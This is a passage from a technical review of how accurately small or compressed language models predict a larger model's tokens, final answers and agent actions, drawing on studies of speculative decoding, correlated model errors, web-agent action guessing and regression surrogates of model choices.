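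Wherever the two models chose different tokens, the large model finished the sentence from the small model's token. A third model, Qwen2.5-72B, then compared the result with the original sentence. It labeled the difference divergent if the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed, and neutral if not. Replacing "Let's think" with "Let us think" was neutral. In a divergent case, the large model wrote that 9999² "is hard" and went on to rewrite the expression, while the small model's token led straight to a numerical answer.

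| Type of question | Tokens that differ | Divergent tokens | Share of differences that are divergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% | 46% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% | 48% |
| All | 10.8% | 4.9% | 46% |

Greedy agreement was therefore about 0.89, and slightly more than half of the mismatches were harmless by this test. The small model still reached a different final answer from the large one on 45% of AIME problems, because a few divergent tokens are enough to change the result of a long solution.

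Fu and colleagues checked the labels by having the small model write everything except the divergent tokens, which the large model supplied. The pair solved 16 of 17 AIME problems that the large model had solved alone. The paper gives the small model's share of the tokens as 3%, but that is almost certainly the large model's share, since only about 3% of mathematics tokens were divergent.

That check required the large model to examine every difference. For practical use, Fu and colleagues trained a router, a small network that takes the small model's internal state and predicted probabilities as input and determines when to call the large model. On mathematics, coding and science questions, the combination averaged 46% accuracy, compared with 50% for the large model and 10% for the small one. The large model wrote only 11% to 15% of the tokens. When they instead trained the router to catch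 every difference, accuracy on AIME fell from 55% to 40%, even though the router called the large model slightly more often. Using calls to correct differences in wording left fewer for the divergent tokens.

The router called the large model most often at the beginning and end of each train of thought. This fits Meng's finding about reflection words, since a model has to choose at those points whether to continue, stop or try something else.

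The 4.9% may still differ from the share of tokens that change the outcome. Two different sentences can lead to the same answer, which would make the figure too high. It would be too low if a change that looked neutral within its sentence altered the answer later, as the parenthesis did in the forking study.

### Good tokens that fail the check

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judge Decoding* that the standard check rejects many good tokens. Their target was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They had GPT-4o, a strong OpenAI model, write full answers to conversation, mathematics and programming prompts. On average, an answer matched the target's greedy choices for only about two tokens before the first mismatch.

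If every token passed with the same probability, an average of two accepted tokens before the first rejection would imply an acceptance rate of about 0.67, well within the usual range for small draft models. The average may be low partly because the test covered only the openings of answers, where there are probably more acceptable phrasings than later on. But in ordinary speculative decoding, the 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged about six accepted tokens per round with the same target. The two tests are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a shared style can matter more for acceptance than the quality of the answer.

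Drafts written by people did no better. Bachmann and colleagues asked the target to summarise Wikipedia articles and used the summaries written by Wikipedia's editors as the draft. The target rejected a substantial share of the tokens. They also swapped the two Llama models, so that the 405-billion-parameter model drafted for the 8-billion-parameter model, and slightly fewer tokens were accepted than before the swap. The definition of acceptance would suggest this, because the overlap between two distributions is the same whichever model is the draft. An acceptance rate therefore cannot show which model is better.

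Bachmann and colleagues built a judge to accept good draft tokens that do not match the target model's. They collected 500 questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and marked by hand where the mistakes occurred in the wrong answers. They used this data to train a single layer to recognise errors from the target's internal activations. A token was then accepted if it passed either the judge or the standard check.

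With the 8-billion-parameter draft, the average number of accepted tokens rose from 6.3 to 19.7, while the target's benchmark scores hardly changed. Longer drafts allowed this increase, but they had added little under the standard check. When Bachmann and colleagues removed programming examples from the judge's training data, the score on a programming test fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, so the judge's learned criterion for errors carried over only partly to a new kind of task.

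*Beyond Tokens* (2026) measured harmless rejections within chains of reasoning. It compared 20,496 pairs of reasoning steps, one written by the draft model without corrections and the other by the target model, and counted two steps as equivalent if each implied the other. By this test, 45.8% of the pairs were equivalent, but the standard check would have rejected at least one token in 56.5% of those equivalent pairs. More than half of all pairs differed in meaning, so many disagreements were real.

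Judging an answer's quality is also different from predicting what the large model would choose. Suppose a traveller asks how to get to another city, and the large model would recommend the train while the small one recommends the bus. If both are sensible, a judge could accept the small model's answer even though it is a wrong prediction of the large model's recommendation. *Judge Decoding* shows that many rejected tokens wouldn't harm an answer's quality, but not that the draft and target models would have made the same choice.

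### Labels that would separate wording from decisions

*Calibrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that a few pairs of draft and target tokens recur very often among rejections. But a list of harmless substitutions can't reliably separate the two kinds of rejection, because the same pair can be interchangeable in one context and not in another.

The target's own probabilities help only partly in identifying which mismatched tokens matter. In *Margins, Not Windows*, Urbán, Kwon and colleagues (2026) accepted a mismatched token if the target gave it at least a fifth of the probability of its top choice. Combined with a change in how the draft builds its guesses, this retained an average of 94% to 96% of the original accuracy for each of three targets. However, Qwen3-8B kept only 82% of its accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, so some tokens that passed this test evidently led to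 wrong answers.

A more direct method is to label a mismatch by its consequences. In *AutoJudge*, Garipov, Velikonivtsev and colleagues (2025) substitute the draft's token, let the target finish the response and check whether the final answer stays the same. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that the search starts with the earliest mismatch, keeps each harmless substitution in the text, and finds the remaining mismatches again before continuing. The labels therefore account for substitutions that are harmless separately but not together.

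Garipov and colleagues trained a classifier on such labels and used it to accept mismatched tokens that it classified as unimportant. On grade-school mathematics with Llama 3.1 70B, this made generation up to twice as fast as ordinary speculative decoding and lowered accuracy by at most 1%. On programming problems, the target accepted at least 25 tokens per round, and accuracy fell by about 2%. So most mismatches on these tasks must have had little effect on whether the answer was correct.

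Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *JuDi* that labels from a single continuation are unreliable. When they repeated the labelling four times, only 25.4% of the tokens marked critical were marked critical every time. The target model's later random choices can change an answer whether or not the substitution mattered. Labelling one set of grade-school problems with a 70-billion-parameter model also took more than 2,700 GPU-hours.

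Sun and colleagues also found that tokens the classifier rated as more important tended to have a larger KL divergence between the draft and the target, while neither model's entropy was a useful guide to the rating. If that pattern holds, α under sampling should reflect important disagreements somewhat better than greedy agreement, which also penalises near-ties.

Preserved accuracy is too loose a standard for predicting decisions, because a system can keep the same score while getting different questions right. It also cannot be applied where there is no correct answer. *SelfJudge* (2025) needs no answer key. It substitutes the draft's token and measures how much this changes the probability that the target assigns to the next part of its own response. For a forecaster, the most useful label would record whether the substitution changes, over many continuations, the choice of interest,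 such as the recommendation or the action.

The labels would also have to cover tokens that the draft got right. Fu et al. and Garipov et al. labelled only mismatches, so their data show how many important tokens the small model missed but not how many there were in total. If the 4.9% of tokens that diverged in the R2R data were all decisions, the small model would have predicted about half of all decisions if they made up 10% of tokens, and about three-quarters if they made up 20%.

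Finding every point where the large model decides something requires substituting plausible alternative tokens at each position, as Bigelow and colleagues did without a draft model. They generated about a million tokens per response, which is practical for a few hundred responses but not for the millions of rounds used to calculate a typical acceptance rate.

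## Does agreement on tokens carry over to whole answers?

Agreement on tokens carries over to whole answers only loosely. Without the target's corrections, even a good draft model soon writes something different from the target, but the two texts often end in the same answer. Two accurate models also agree on most questions because both are right, even if neither can predict the other's mistakes. In one test comparing frontier models with much smaller ones, the two groups' mistakes were almost unrelated.

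### Corrected and free-running prediction

An acceptance rate measures how well the small model predicts the target's tokens when every guess starts from text that the target has accepted. When the small model writes a whole response by itself, nothing corrects its errors, so after its first wrong token it is continuing a text that the target never wrote.

If each token is accepted independently with the same probability α, the probability that n in a row are accepted is αⁿ. For α = 0.9, the probability of accepting 100 tokens in a row is about 0.00003. For α = 0.99, it is about 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004 for 1,000. Under greedy decoding, αⁿ is also the probability that the small model, generating on its own, produces exactly the same n tokens as the large one.

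Real acceptance rates vary and are correlated across tokens, so long matches are more common than they would be with a constant, independent rate. Suppose α is 0.99 for half of all responses and 0.81 for the other half. The average is 0.9, but the chance that 100 tokens in a row match is 0.18, nearly all of it from the responses where α is 0.99.

These figures limit how often two models write identical text, not how often they reach the same conclusion. Asked whether 91 is prime, one model might write "No, 91 is 7 times 13" and another "Since 7 divides 91, it isn't prime". The texts differ from the first word, but the answer is the same. In general,

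P(same answer) = P(same text) + P(different text) × P(same answer, given different text).

For a long response, P(same text) is close to zero, so agreement between whole answers depends almost entirely on the last factor, which an acceptance rate does not measure.

In the *R2R* experiments, the small model's top choice differed from the large model's at 6.8% of mathematics tokens. If every token had that same chance of differing, the chance of matching 1,000 in a row would be less than one in 10³⁰. The two models still gave the same final answer on 55% of AIME problems.

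### Checking whole reasoning steps

Some systems have the small model draft a whole reasoning step, such as a sentence or a paragraph, and accept it even if the large model would have worded it differently. In *SpecReason*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) had the large model score each drafted step from 0 to 9 for usefulness. They kept the step if its score reached a threshold, such as 7, and otherwise had the large model write that step itself. Scoring a step takes about as long as generating one or two tokens.

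Pan and colleagues paired two 32-billion-parameter models with two 1.5-billion-parameter ones on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The small models supplied between 36.5% and 80% of the steps, and accuracy was 0.4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the large model worked alone. Much of this gain arose because responses were limited to 8,192 tokens and the small models used fewer words, so the combination reached an answer within the limit more often. For one pair on AIME, the advantage was 16.2 points with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 4.7 points with 8,192. Laxer scoring reduced accuracy, which fell from 39.3% to 22.3% on a subset of AIME when the threshold was lowered from 7 to 3.

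Like the judge in *Judge Decoding*, a usefulness score tests quality, not prediction. A method from Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning*, comes closer. (This is a different group from the one behind *R2R*, despite the shared surnames.) It works as follows:

1. The small model drafts several steps in a row.
2. At the start of each drafted step, the large model writes its own version of that step from the same preceding text.
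3. A third model, with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the two versions mean the same.
4. The software keeps the drafted steps up to the first mismatch and uses the large model's version there.

With DeepSeek reasoning models of 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, the share of steps that passed ranged from 35% on graduate-level science to 63% on grade-school mathematics. With a pair of Qwen3 models, it ranged from 30% to 53%. Final accuracy ranged from 2.1 points below that of the large model alone to about 1 point above it.

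Fu and colleagues also compared methods for accepting steps from the DeepSeek pair. One method, embedding similarity, converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists.

| Rule for accepting steps | Grade-school maths: accepted | Accuracy | AIME: accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (large model alone) | – | 91.8% | – | 70.8% |
| Judge finds the same meaning | 63% | 92.8% | 47% | 69.2% |
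| High embedding similarity | 37% | 92.3% | 38% | 66.7% |
| Usefulness score of 9 | 93% | 85.9% | 39% | 58.3% |
| Random choice | 50% | 88.3% | 40% | 59.6% |
| All (small model alone) | – | 77.6% | – | 28.5% |

Accepting half of the steps at random lowered accuracy on grade-school problems by only 3.5 points, so preserved accuracy on easy problems is weak evidence that the accepted steps matched the large model's. On AIME, random acceptance lowered accuracy by 11 points, while the judge accepted more steps and lowered it by less than 2, so the judge's decisions did reflect something that affects accuracy. AIME scores varied by several points between runs, so small differences between them mean little.

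The table also shows how much the corrections matter. When each step started from corrected text, the judge found nearly half of the small model's AIME steps equivalent to the large model's. Without corrections, the small model solved 28.5% of the problems, against the large model's 70.8%. Errors compound over steps as they do over tokens. If each step passed independently with probability 0.47, the chance of 20 passing in a row would be about 3 in 10 million. That figure somewhat understates the small model's ability, because the large model sampled its steps at a temperature of 0.6, so even an exact copy of it would have failed some of the checks.

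### Flipped tokens and flipped answers

A compressed copy of a model, which stores the weights less precisely or leaves some out, should be one of the best surrogates. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) measured how often compression changes a model's most likely token when the original and the copy read the same text. This flip rate is one minus the greedy agreement.

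Across 802 altered copies of 19 open models, the flip rate was close to the average total variation distance between the original's and the copy's probabilities. The median ratio between the two was 1.05, and 95% of ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average distance of 0.04 would typically mean that about 4% of top tokens change.

Individual positions do not follow this rule. In the earlier two-token examples, the top token changed in a near-tie at a distance of only 0.02, while a clear favourite stayed on top at a distance of 0.3. Felicio proves only that a flip requires a distance of at least half the gap between the original's top two probabilities. For another token to become the most likely, the old top token's loss and the new one's gain must together cover the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation distance. This bound would allow far more flips than Felicio observed.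 The near-equality is a regularity in how real models spread their probabilities, and adding random noise to a model's scores reproduces it closely.

The relationship also held for draft models. Across 20 pairs in which the draft was a different, usually smaller model from the target's family, the total variation distance predicted the flip rate with an average error of 3.6%. In vLLM, it predicted greedy acceptance for two Qwen3 targets with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. For such pairs, acceptance rates under greedy decoding and sampling should be similar if both are measured on the same text. Leviathan and colleagues found that the smallest T5 draft's greedy rate on translation was 13 points higher than its sampling rate, but they measured the two rates on different texts, one decoded greedily and one sampled, so the gap doesn't necessarily contradict this.

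The flip rate poorly predicts how much a model's answers get worse. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Both changed nearly the same share of top tokens, but one lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8. Felicio did not study how changed tokens compound when the pruned model generates text from its own earlier tokens.

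Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports that compressing a 27-billion-parameter decision model to about 4 bits per weight changed 3.2% of its decisions with no measurable change in accuracy, because newly correct and newly wrong decisions nearly cancelled out. Changing only the serving software flipped about 0.5% of decisions, which limits how well any surrogate could predict the model without information about how it will be run.

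Weaker models' answers are less stable when their weights change slightly. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model gave different answers from the original on 5% of multiple-choice questions, although their accuracy was nearly the same (49.6% and 49.5%). A copy with about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8% but disagreed with the 8-bit copy on 15.8% of questions. A model that gets only half the questions right probably gives its top choices nearly equal probabilities on many of them, so slight changes to its weights can change which one it picks.

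*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports an extreme case in which Vicuna-7B scored 0.52 on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, both before and after light compression. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of results was only 0.106, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A score of 0.52 is close to guessing, so the model had little stable behaviour to preserve.

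### Guessing an answer before the reasoning ends

A surrogate can also be the same model with less time to reason. In *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning partway and had it draft a final answer, while the model continued reasoning in a second copy of the request. When the reasoning finished, the model checked the draft from left to right under the standard acceptance rule.

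With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, an average of 275 tokens passed before the first rejection on tasks that asked for a whole program class, compared with 97 on long structured tasks and 57 on short functions. If the acceptance rate were constant, an average of 275 would require a rate of at least 0.996, well above the usual rates for small draft models. More likely, some drafts matched for very long stretches and others failed early. The opening of a program may also be easy to predict from the request.

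Drafts often agreed with the final answer again after the first mismatch, for example when the two differed only in a variable name. Valluri and colleagues therefore also copied phrases from the draft. This recovered another 674 tokens per answer on the class-writing task, though some may have repeated the prompt or earlier parts of the answer. Overall, the method cut response times by 2.9% to 24.1% across two models and three benchmarks.

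Much of a long, structured answer can therefore be determined before the reasoning ends. But Valluri and colleagues found that drafts were useful only after the model had done a substantial part of its reasoning, so predicting the answer this way saves much less compute than using a small model would. They also compared the text of the drafts and final answers, not what the answers meant or did. A draft program could share most of its lines with the final one and still behave differently, and a draft that said the same thing in other words would count as a failure.

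### How two accurate models can agree by chance

The most direct way to measure agreement on answers is to give two models the same questions and compare their choices. But raw agreement is misleading because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Suppose a large and a small model each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. The table compares two cases. In the first, their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. In the second, they share many errors.

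| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| Only one right | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3.3 | 50 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6.7 | 10 |
| Overall agreement | 81% | 91% |
| Large model's errors predicted | 3% | 50% |

In the first case, the small model's answer matches the large model's on 81% of questions, but it predicts only about 3 of the large model's 100 errors. An answer key would match the large model more often, on 90% of questions, but would predict none of its errors. In the second case, the two models agree on 91% of questions, only ten points more than in the first, but the small model predicts half of the large model's errors.

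Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. If the accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and each question has m options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

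In the example this is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813, so κ is 0 in the first case and 0.52 in the second. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their final choices. Observed agreement is then the probability that independent draws from the two models match. For two models that split 51/49 and 49/51, this is only about 0.50, although their acceptance rate under sampling would be 0.98. Models with nearly identical probabilities can therefore score low on CAPA when both are uncertain.

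### How often models make the same mistakes

Real models make the same errors more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, shared a base architecture, or were more accurate.

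Some of this agreement comes from the questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one wrong option was especially attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by estimating chance agreement from how often other models' wrong answers match on the same question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, models still shared errors more often than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar.

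This correction removes some agreement that is useful to a forecaster. If a small model gives the same wrong answer to a trick question as the large one, it has still predicted the large one's answer. The correction matters when judging whether the small model would also predict the large one's answers to questions without an obvious trap.

Numerical answers show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for two answers from the same model, so a second run of a model predicted its errors much better than a run of a different model did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasts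 of real events. Part of that correlation probably comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

Most of these comparisons involve models of roughly similar ability. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more capable groups. This is encouraging for predicting one strong model's mistakes from another's, but it doesn't show that a weak model can predict a strong one's mistakes.

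Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested this directly in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by asking models which of two responses was better. With only two options, any two models that misjudged a pair gave the same wrong answer. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. The average error correlation between frontier models and open-weight models with at most 9 billion parameters was only 0.07.

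These correlations imply that a frontier judge's errors predict another frontier judge's much better than a small judge's errors do. If two frontier judges each err on 8% of pairs, with a correlation of 0.56, one is wrong about 60% of the time when the other is wrong and about 4% of the time when the other is right. In the test, frontier judges erred on about 11% of pairs on average and small judges on about 34%. At those rates, with a correlation of 0.07, a small judge's errors barely help predict a frontier judge's, because the small judge is wrong on about 43% of the pairs that the frontier judge gets wrong and about 33% of those that the frontier judge gets right.

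The small judges were general-purpose models from 2024 that weren't trained to imitate the frontier models. They were right only about two-thirds of the time, when guessing would be right half the time, so many of their errors may have been close to random. A stronger small model, or one distilled from the large model, might share more of the large model's errors.

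## How well do cheap models predict an agent's next action?

In most published tests, a cheap model given one guess correctly predicts an agent's next action between an eighth and a third of the time. That is far below the usual acceptance rates for tokens, but an action counts as correct only if every detail matches, and the cheap model has to guess it without seeing the agent's reasoning. Repeated choices between two options are much easier to predict, and a regression with five fitted parameters got 80% of them right. Models like this regression can fail when the agent meets situations unlike those in their training data.

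### From guessed tokens to guessed actions

An agent, in this sense, is a language model that works through a task by acting. It searches a database, clicks a link or runs a command, reads the result and then chooses its next action. Every step involves waiting for the model to decide and for the environment to respond. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, note that a chess game between two strong models can take an hour, and they use guessing to overlap some of the waits:

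1. While the large model is choosing an action, or the environment is preparing its response, a faster model guesses the result.
2. The software starts the next step as if the guess were right.
3. When the real result arrives, the software compares it with the guess. If they match, it keeps the work it has already done. Otherwise it discards that work and carries on as usual.

Running a predicted action early only works if the action changes nothing or the software can undo it. Looking up an order early does no harm if the prediction is wrong, but cancelling the order would.

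The guess doesn't affect which action the large model chooses, and the two are compared only afterwards. The share of matches therefore measures how often the guesses are correct, unlike an acceptance rate for sampled tokens.

### Chess moves, shop enquiries and searches

The best result in *Speculative Actions* comes from chess. While one player was thinking, the software guessed up to three moves and began working out a reply to each. One of the guesses was right 54.7% of the time, averaged over five runs, and the games took 19.5% less time as a result.

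However, the guesser and the player were the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5, with the guesser set to low reasoning effort and the player to high. Ye and colleagues chose this pairing because it gave the most accurate guesses. The result therefore shows how often a model's guesses at low effort include the move it would choose at high effort, not how well a small model predicts a large one. Allowing three guesses also raises the figure. The chance that at least one is right can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so if the first guess was the most accurate of the three, it could have been right as little as 18% of the time.

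In a simulated online shop, the guesser had to predict the next message from the customer, played by another language model, and then the database calls the agent would make in response. It also had to predict how many calls the agent would make, so the number of guesses varied. Between 22% and 38% of the calls were correct, depending on the model. Stronger models did better, and pooling the guesses of two models did better still. Some misses may come from wrong guesses about the customer rather than the agent.

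On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia searches, accuracy reached 46% with three guesses. Here the guesser predicted what Wikipedia would return, and the agent's own model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then chose its next search as if the guess were right. The 46% therefore measures how often a guessed article led to the same next step as the real one, not how often a cheap model predicted the step. Stronger guessers often scored lower. Ye and colleagues attribute this to more varied wording, since two searches for the same list of physics laureates count as different if their word order differs.

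### Guessing clicks on web pages

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Speculate with Memory*, provide a cleaner test of one model predicting another. They recorded agents at work and had GPT-4.1-mini predict each next step, with one guess per step. They also tested whether records of the agent's earlier tasks would help. These records took three forms:

- a table of how often each type of action followed another;
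- a store of past situations, from which the software retrieved the most similar ones along with what the agent had done;
- a list of mistakes that the guesser had made repeatedly.

The table shows the results without these records and with the best combination of them.

| Test | Agent | What the guesser predicts | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | GPT-5-mini | Agent's action | 19.8% | 23.7% |
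| VisualWebArena | GPT-5-mini | Agent's action | 12.5% | 17.4% |
| Customer service | GPT-5.4 | Environment's reply, then agent's action | 12.7% | 19.9% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-5.4 | Environment's reply, then agent's action | 20.5% | 27.5% |
| Household tasks | GPT-5.4 | Environment's reply | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| Planning puzzles | GPT-5.4 | Environment's reply | 17.6% | 33.8% |

WebArena has 812 tasks on shopping, forum and content-management sites, and VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that also involve images. The rates for both count exact matches on read-only actions, such as opening a page. The agent in these two tests was GPT-5-mini, which is newer than the guesser but is also one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the gap between them may be modest. For customer service and HotpotQA, the agent was GPT-5.4, whose tokens cost about six to nine times as much as the guesser's. The figures in those rows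 count only whether the guesser predicted the agent's action correctly, which it had to do before the environment had replied.

The main source of error on the web was the numbering of page elements. The agent clicks a button or link by giving its number, which the software assigns arbitrarily and which can change each time the page loads. The guesser can't look up the number because it doesn't have the page's structure when it predicts. It might correctly expect the agent to open a certain product but name element 7 instead of element 12. On WebArena, the exact-match rate at the first step it predicted was 40% without memory and 56% with it. At that step, the agent was usually navigating the site in a general way. The rate fell at later steps, when the agent's actions involved particular elements.

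Memory helped on the web almost from the beginning, and its advantage did not clearly grow as more tasks accumulated. A few records of the agent's behavior on these sites apparently provided most of the benefit. Allowing three guesses instead of one added 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points across the six tests.

The guesser was also less accurate when the agent failed, which is when a warning about the agent's behaviour would have been most useful. With memory, the exact-match rate on WebArena was 28.3% for tasks that the agent completed and 21.0% for those it failed. On HotpotQA, the rates were 34.6% and 18.5%. Li and colleagues suggest that successful runs follow standard patterns, while failed ones involve more erratic searching. Another possible explanation is that the agent's actions may be harder to predict on difficult tasks, which it is also more likely to fail.

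Stronger models did not always predict better. With memory, GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model tested, predicted 30.3% of GPT-5.4's actions in customer service, while the larger GPT-5.4-mini predicted 24.2%. On HotpotQA, nano predicted 23.4% and mini 32.8%. When Li and colleagues ran the agent live on HotpotQA instead of replaying recorded runs, GPT-4.1-mini's hit rate was 40% over 610 steps, compared with 27.5% in the replay. Differences of a few points between such figures therefore mean little.

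### Predicting the environment's reply

The last two rows of the table cover predictions about the environment rather than the agent. In the household tasks, for example, the guesser predicts what the simulator will output after the agent acts. Memory more than doubled accuracy on these tasks because the simulator's output is repetitive.

The highest exact-match figure in this area is also for predicting the environment's output. *OBSSPEC* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the output of terminal commands run by an 8-billion-parameter agent. Over 47,762 attempts, the prediction matched the entire output 66.4% of the time and was wrong 30.5% of the time. In the other 3.1%, the command finished before the prediction did.

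Many of these outputs are easy to predict. A command that creates a folder normally prints nothing, and one that displays a file often repeats text the agent has already read or written. Predictions were right 80% of the time for the file-display command, which made up 41% of all calls. They were right 48.5% of the time for Python programs and almost never for the command that prints the current date.

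The small model already had the agent's command when it made its guess, so none of this required it to predict a choice. It only had to predict the environment's response, and a file's contents are the same whoever opens it. Predicting the environment does matter for forecasting several steps ahead, because each later choice depends on what the agent has found out by then.

The agent still affects the result through the commands it runs. Montgomery and colleagues were training the agent at the same time, and its commands changed as it learned. When they stopped updating the small model after 100 training steps, it was 4.8 points less accurate than an updated version by step 200, and the gap kept widening. So even a model that predicts the environment can become outdated when the agent changes.

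### Why action rates and token rates are not comparable

An exact-match rate of 20% looks poor beside a token acceptance rate of 70%, but the two measure different things.

An action is usually several tokens long, and one wrong token makes the whole action wrong. If an action took 15 tokens and the cheap model matched each with an independent probability of 0.9, it would get the whole action right 21% of the time. Real token acceptance rates can't be converted into action accuracy this way, because much of an action is fixed formatting that any model can reproduce, and the difficulty lies in a few tokens, such as a search phrase or an element number. Those tokens can also vary without changing the action's purpose, and exact matching rejects such harmless differences in wording, just as the standard token check does.

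The agent's reasoning makes a larger difference. A draft model predicts each token from everything the target has written so far, including its reasoning. If the target has just written that it should open the order history, the tokens of the matching command are easy to predict. An action guesser must work in parallel with the agent to save time, so it has to predict the action before that reasoning exists. A draft model could therefore have a high acceptance rate on an agent's actions and still predict them poorly in advance.

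The number of possible actions also varies between environments. A chess position typically offers a few dozen legal moves, and a shop's software perhaps 15 types of request, each with its own details. A search query can be any phrase. The same exact-match rate can therefore reflect very different amounts of skill in different environments.

The tests leave out many of the actions people would most want to predict, such as purchases, deletions and messages to other people. Li and colleagues count only read-only actions on the web and in customer service, because the software could not safely carry out the others in advance. The excluded actions could be easier to predict than clicks, since they often follow from the task, or harder, since the agent may weigh them more carefully.

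An exact-match rate would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often a second run of the same agent chooses the same action. A cheap model that matched 24% of actions would do about half as well as rerunning the agent if the agent repeated itself 50% of the time, but only about a quarter as well if it repeated itself 95% of the time.

### Surrogates trained on a model's choices

The guessers in these tests were mostly general-purpose models that had not been trained to imitate the agent. Such training can help, but an early study suggests it has limits. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained language models to predict simple properties of a model's response to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would favour a short-term option. They trained both GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B on examples of Llama's behaviour. On new prompts, GPT-4o predicted Llama's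 behaviour correctly about 32% of the time, while Llama predicted its own correctly about 48% of the time.

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less well than Llama did, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable and had been trained on examples of that behaviour. Binder and colleagues interpret the gap as evidence of introspection, meaning that Llama had information about itself that the training examples did not contain. Llama's advantage did not extend to more complex tasks. Self-prediction also requires running the full model, although answering a short question about a response takes less computation than generating a long response.

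Much simpler surrogates can work when the choices all have the same form. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Every choice involved a trade-off, because each option was better than the other on at least one attribute.

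For each model and theme, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices:

log(P(A)/P(B)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢdᵢ.

dᵢ is how many levels higher option A is than option B on attribute i, βᵢ is the weight of that attribute, and β₀ accounts for any tendency to favour the first option. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for efficacy and 0.8 for safety, and β₀ is zero. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, one level worse on safety and equal on the rest, the right-hand side is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the model should choose A about 60% of the time.

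The regression predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, averaged over three themes and eight model settings. The settings were four models (two sizes of GPT-5, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B), each with and without extended reasoning. Accuracy ranged from about 65% for Ministral with reasoning on the software theme to 89% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on the policy theme. Counting the attributes on which each option was better was 17% less accurate on average, so the fitted weights added information.

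The models' inconsistency limits how much better any surrogate could do. Freedman and Toni asked about each problem 12 times, varying the order of the options and attributes, and two answers to the same problem agreed 73% of the time. A model that chose its preferred option 84% of the time on every problem would produce that level of agreement, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. A predictor that ignored the order could then be right at most 84% of the time. With the same overall agreement, the limit would be lower if the models were more consistent on some problems than on others. The regression therefore seems to be close to the limit. It also matched the model's most common answer to a problem 87% of the time.

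The regression was even a better guide to what drove a choice than the model's own explanation. When Freedman and Toni asked the models which attribute mattered most, the models named the one with the largest contribution in the regression only 61% of the time. For 314 cases of disagreement, they tested what happened when one attribute was removed from the problem. Removing the regression's top attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. A model's past choices are therefore a better basis for predicting such choices than its stated reasons.

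This success depends on a very favourable setting, in which the problems were already reduced to four ratings and the regression had thousands of choices of exactly the same kind to learn from. A web agent's next click has no such summary. Still, the result shows that a predictor can be far simpler than a language model when a choice depends on a few known factors.

### Surrogates in simulated populations

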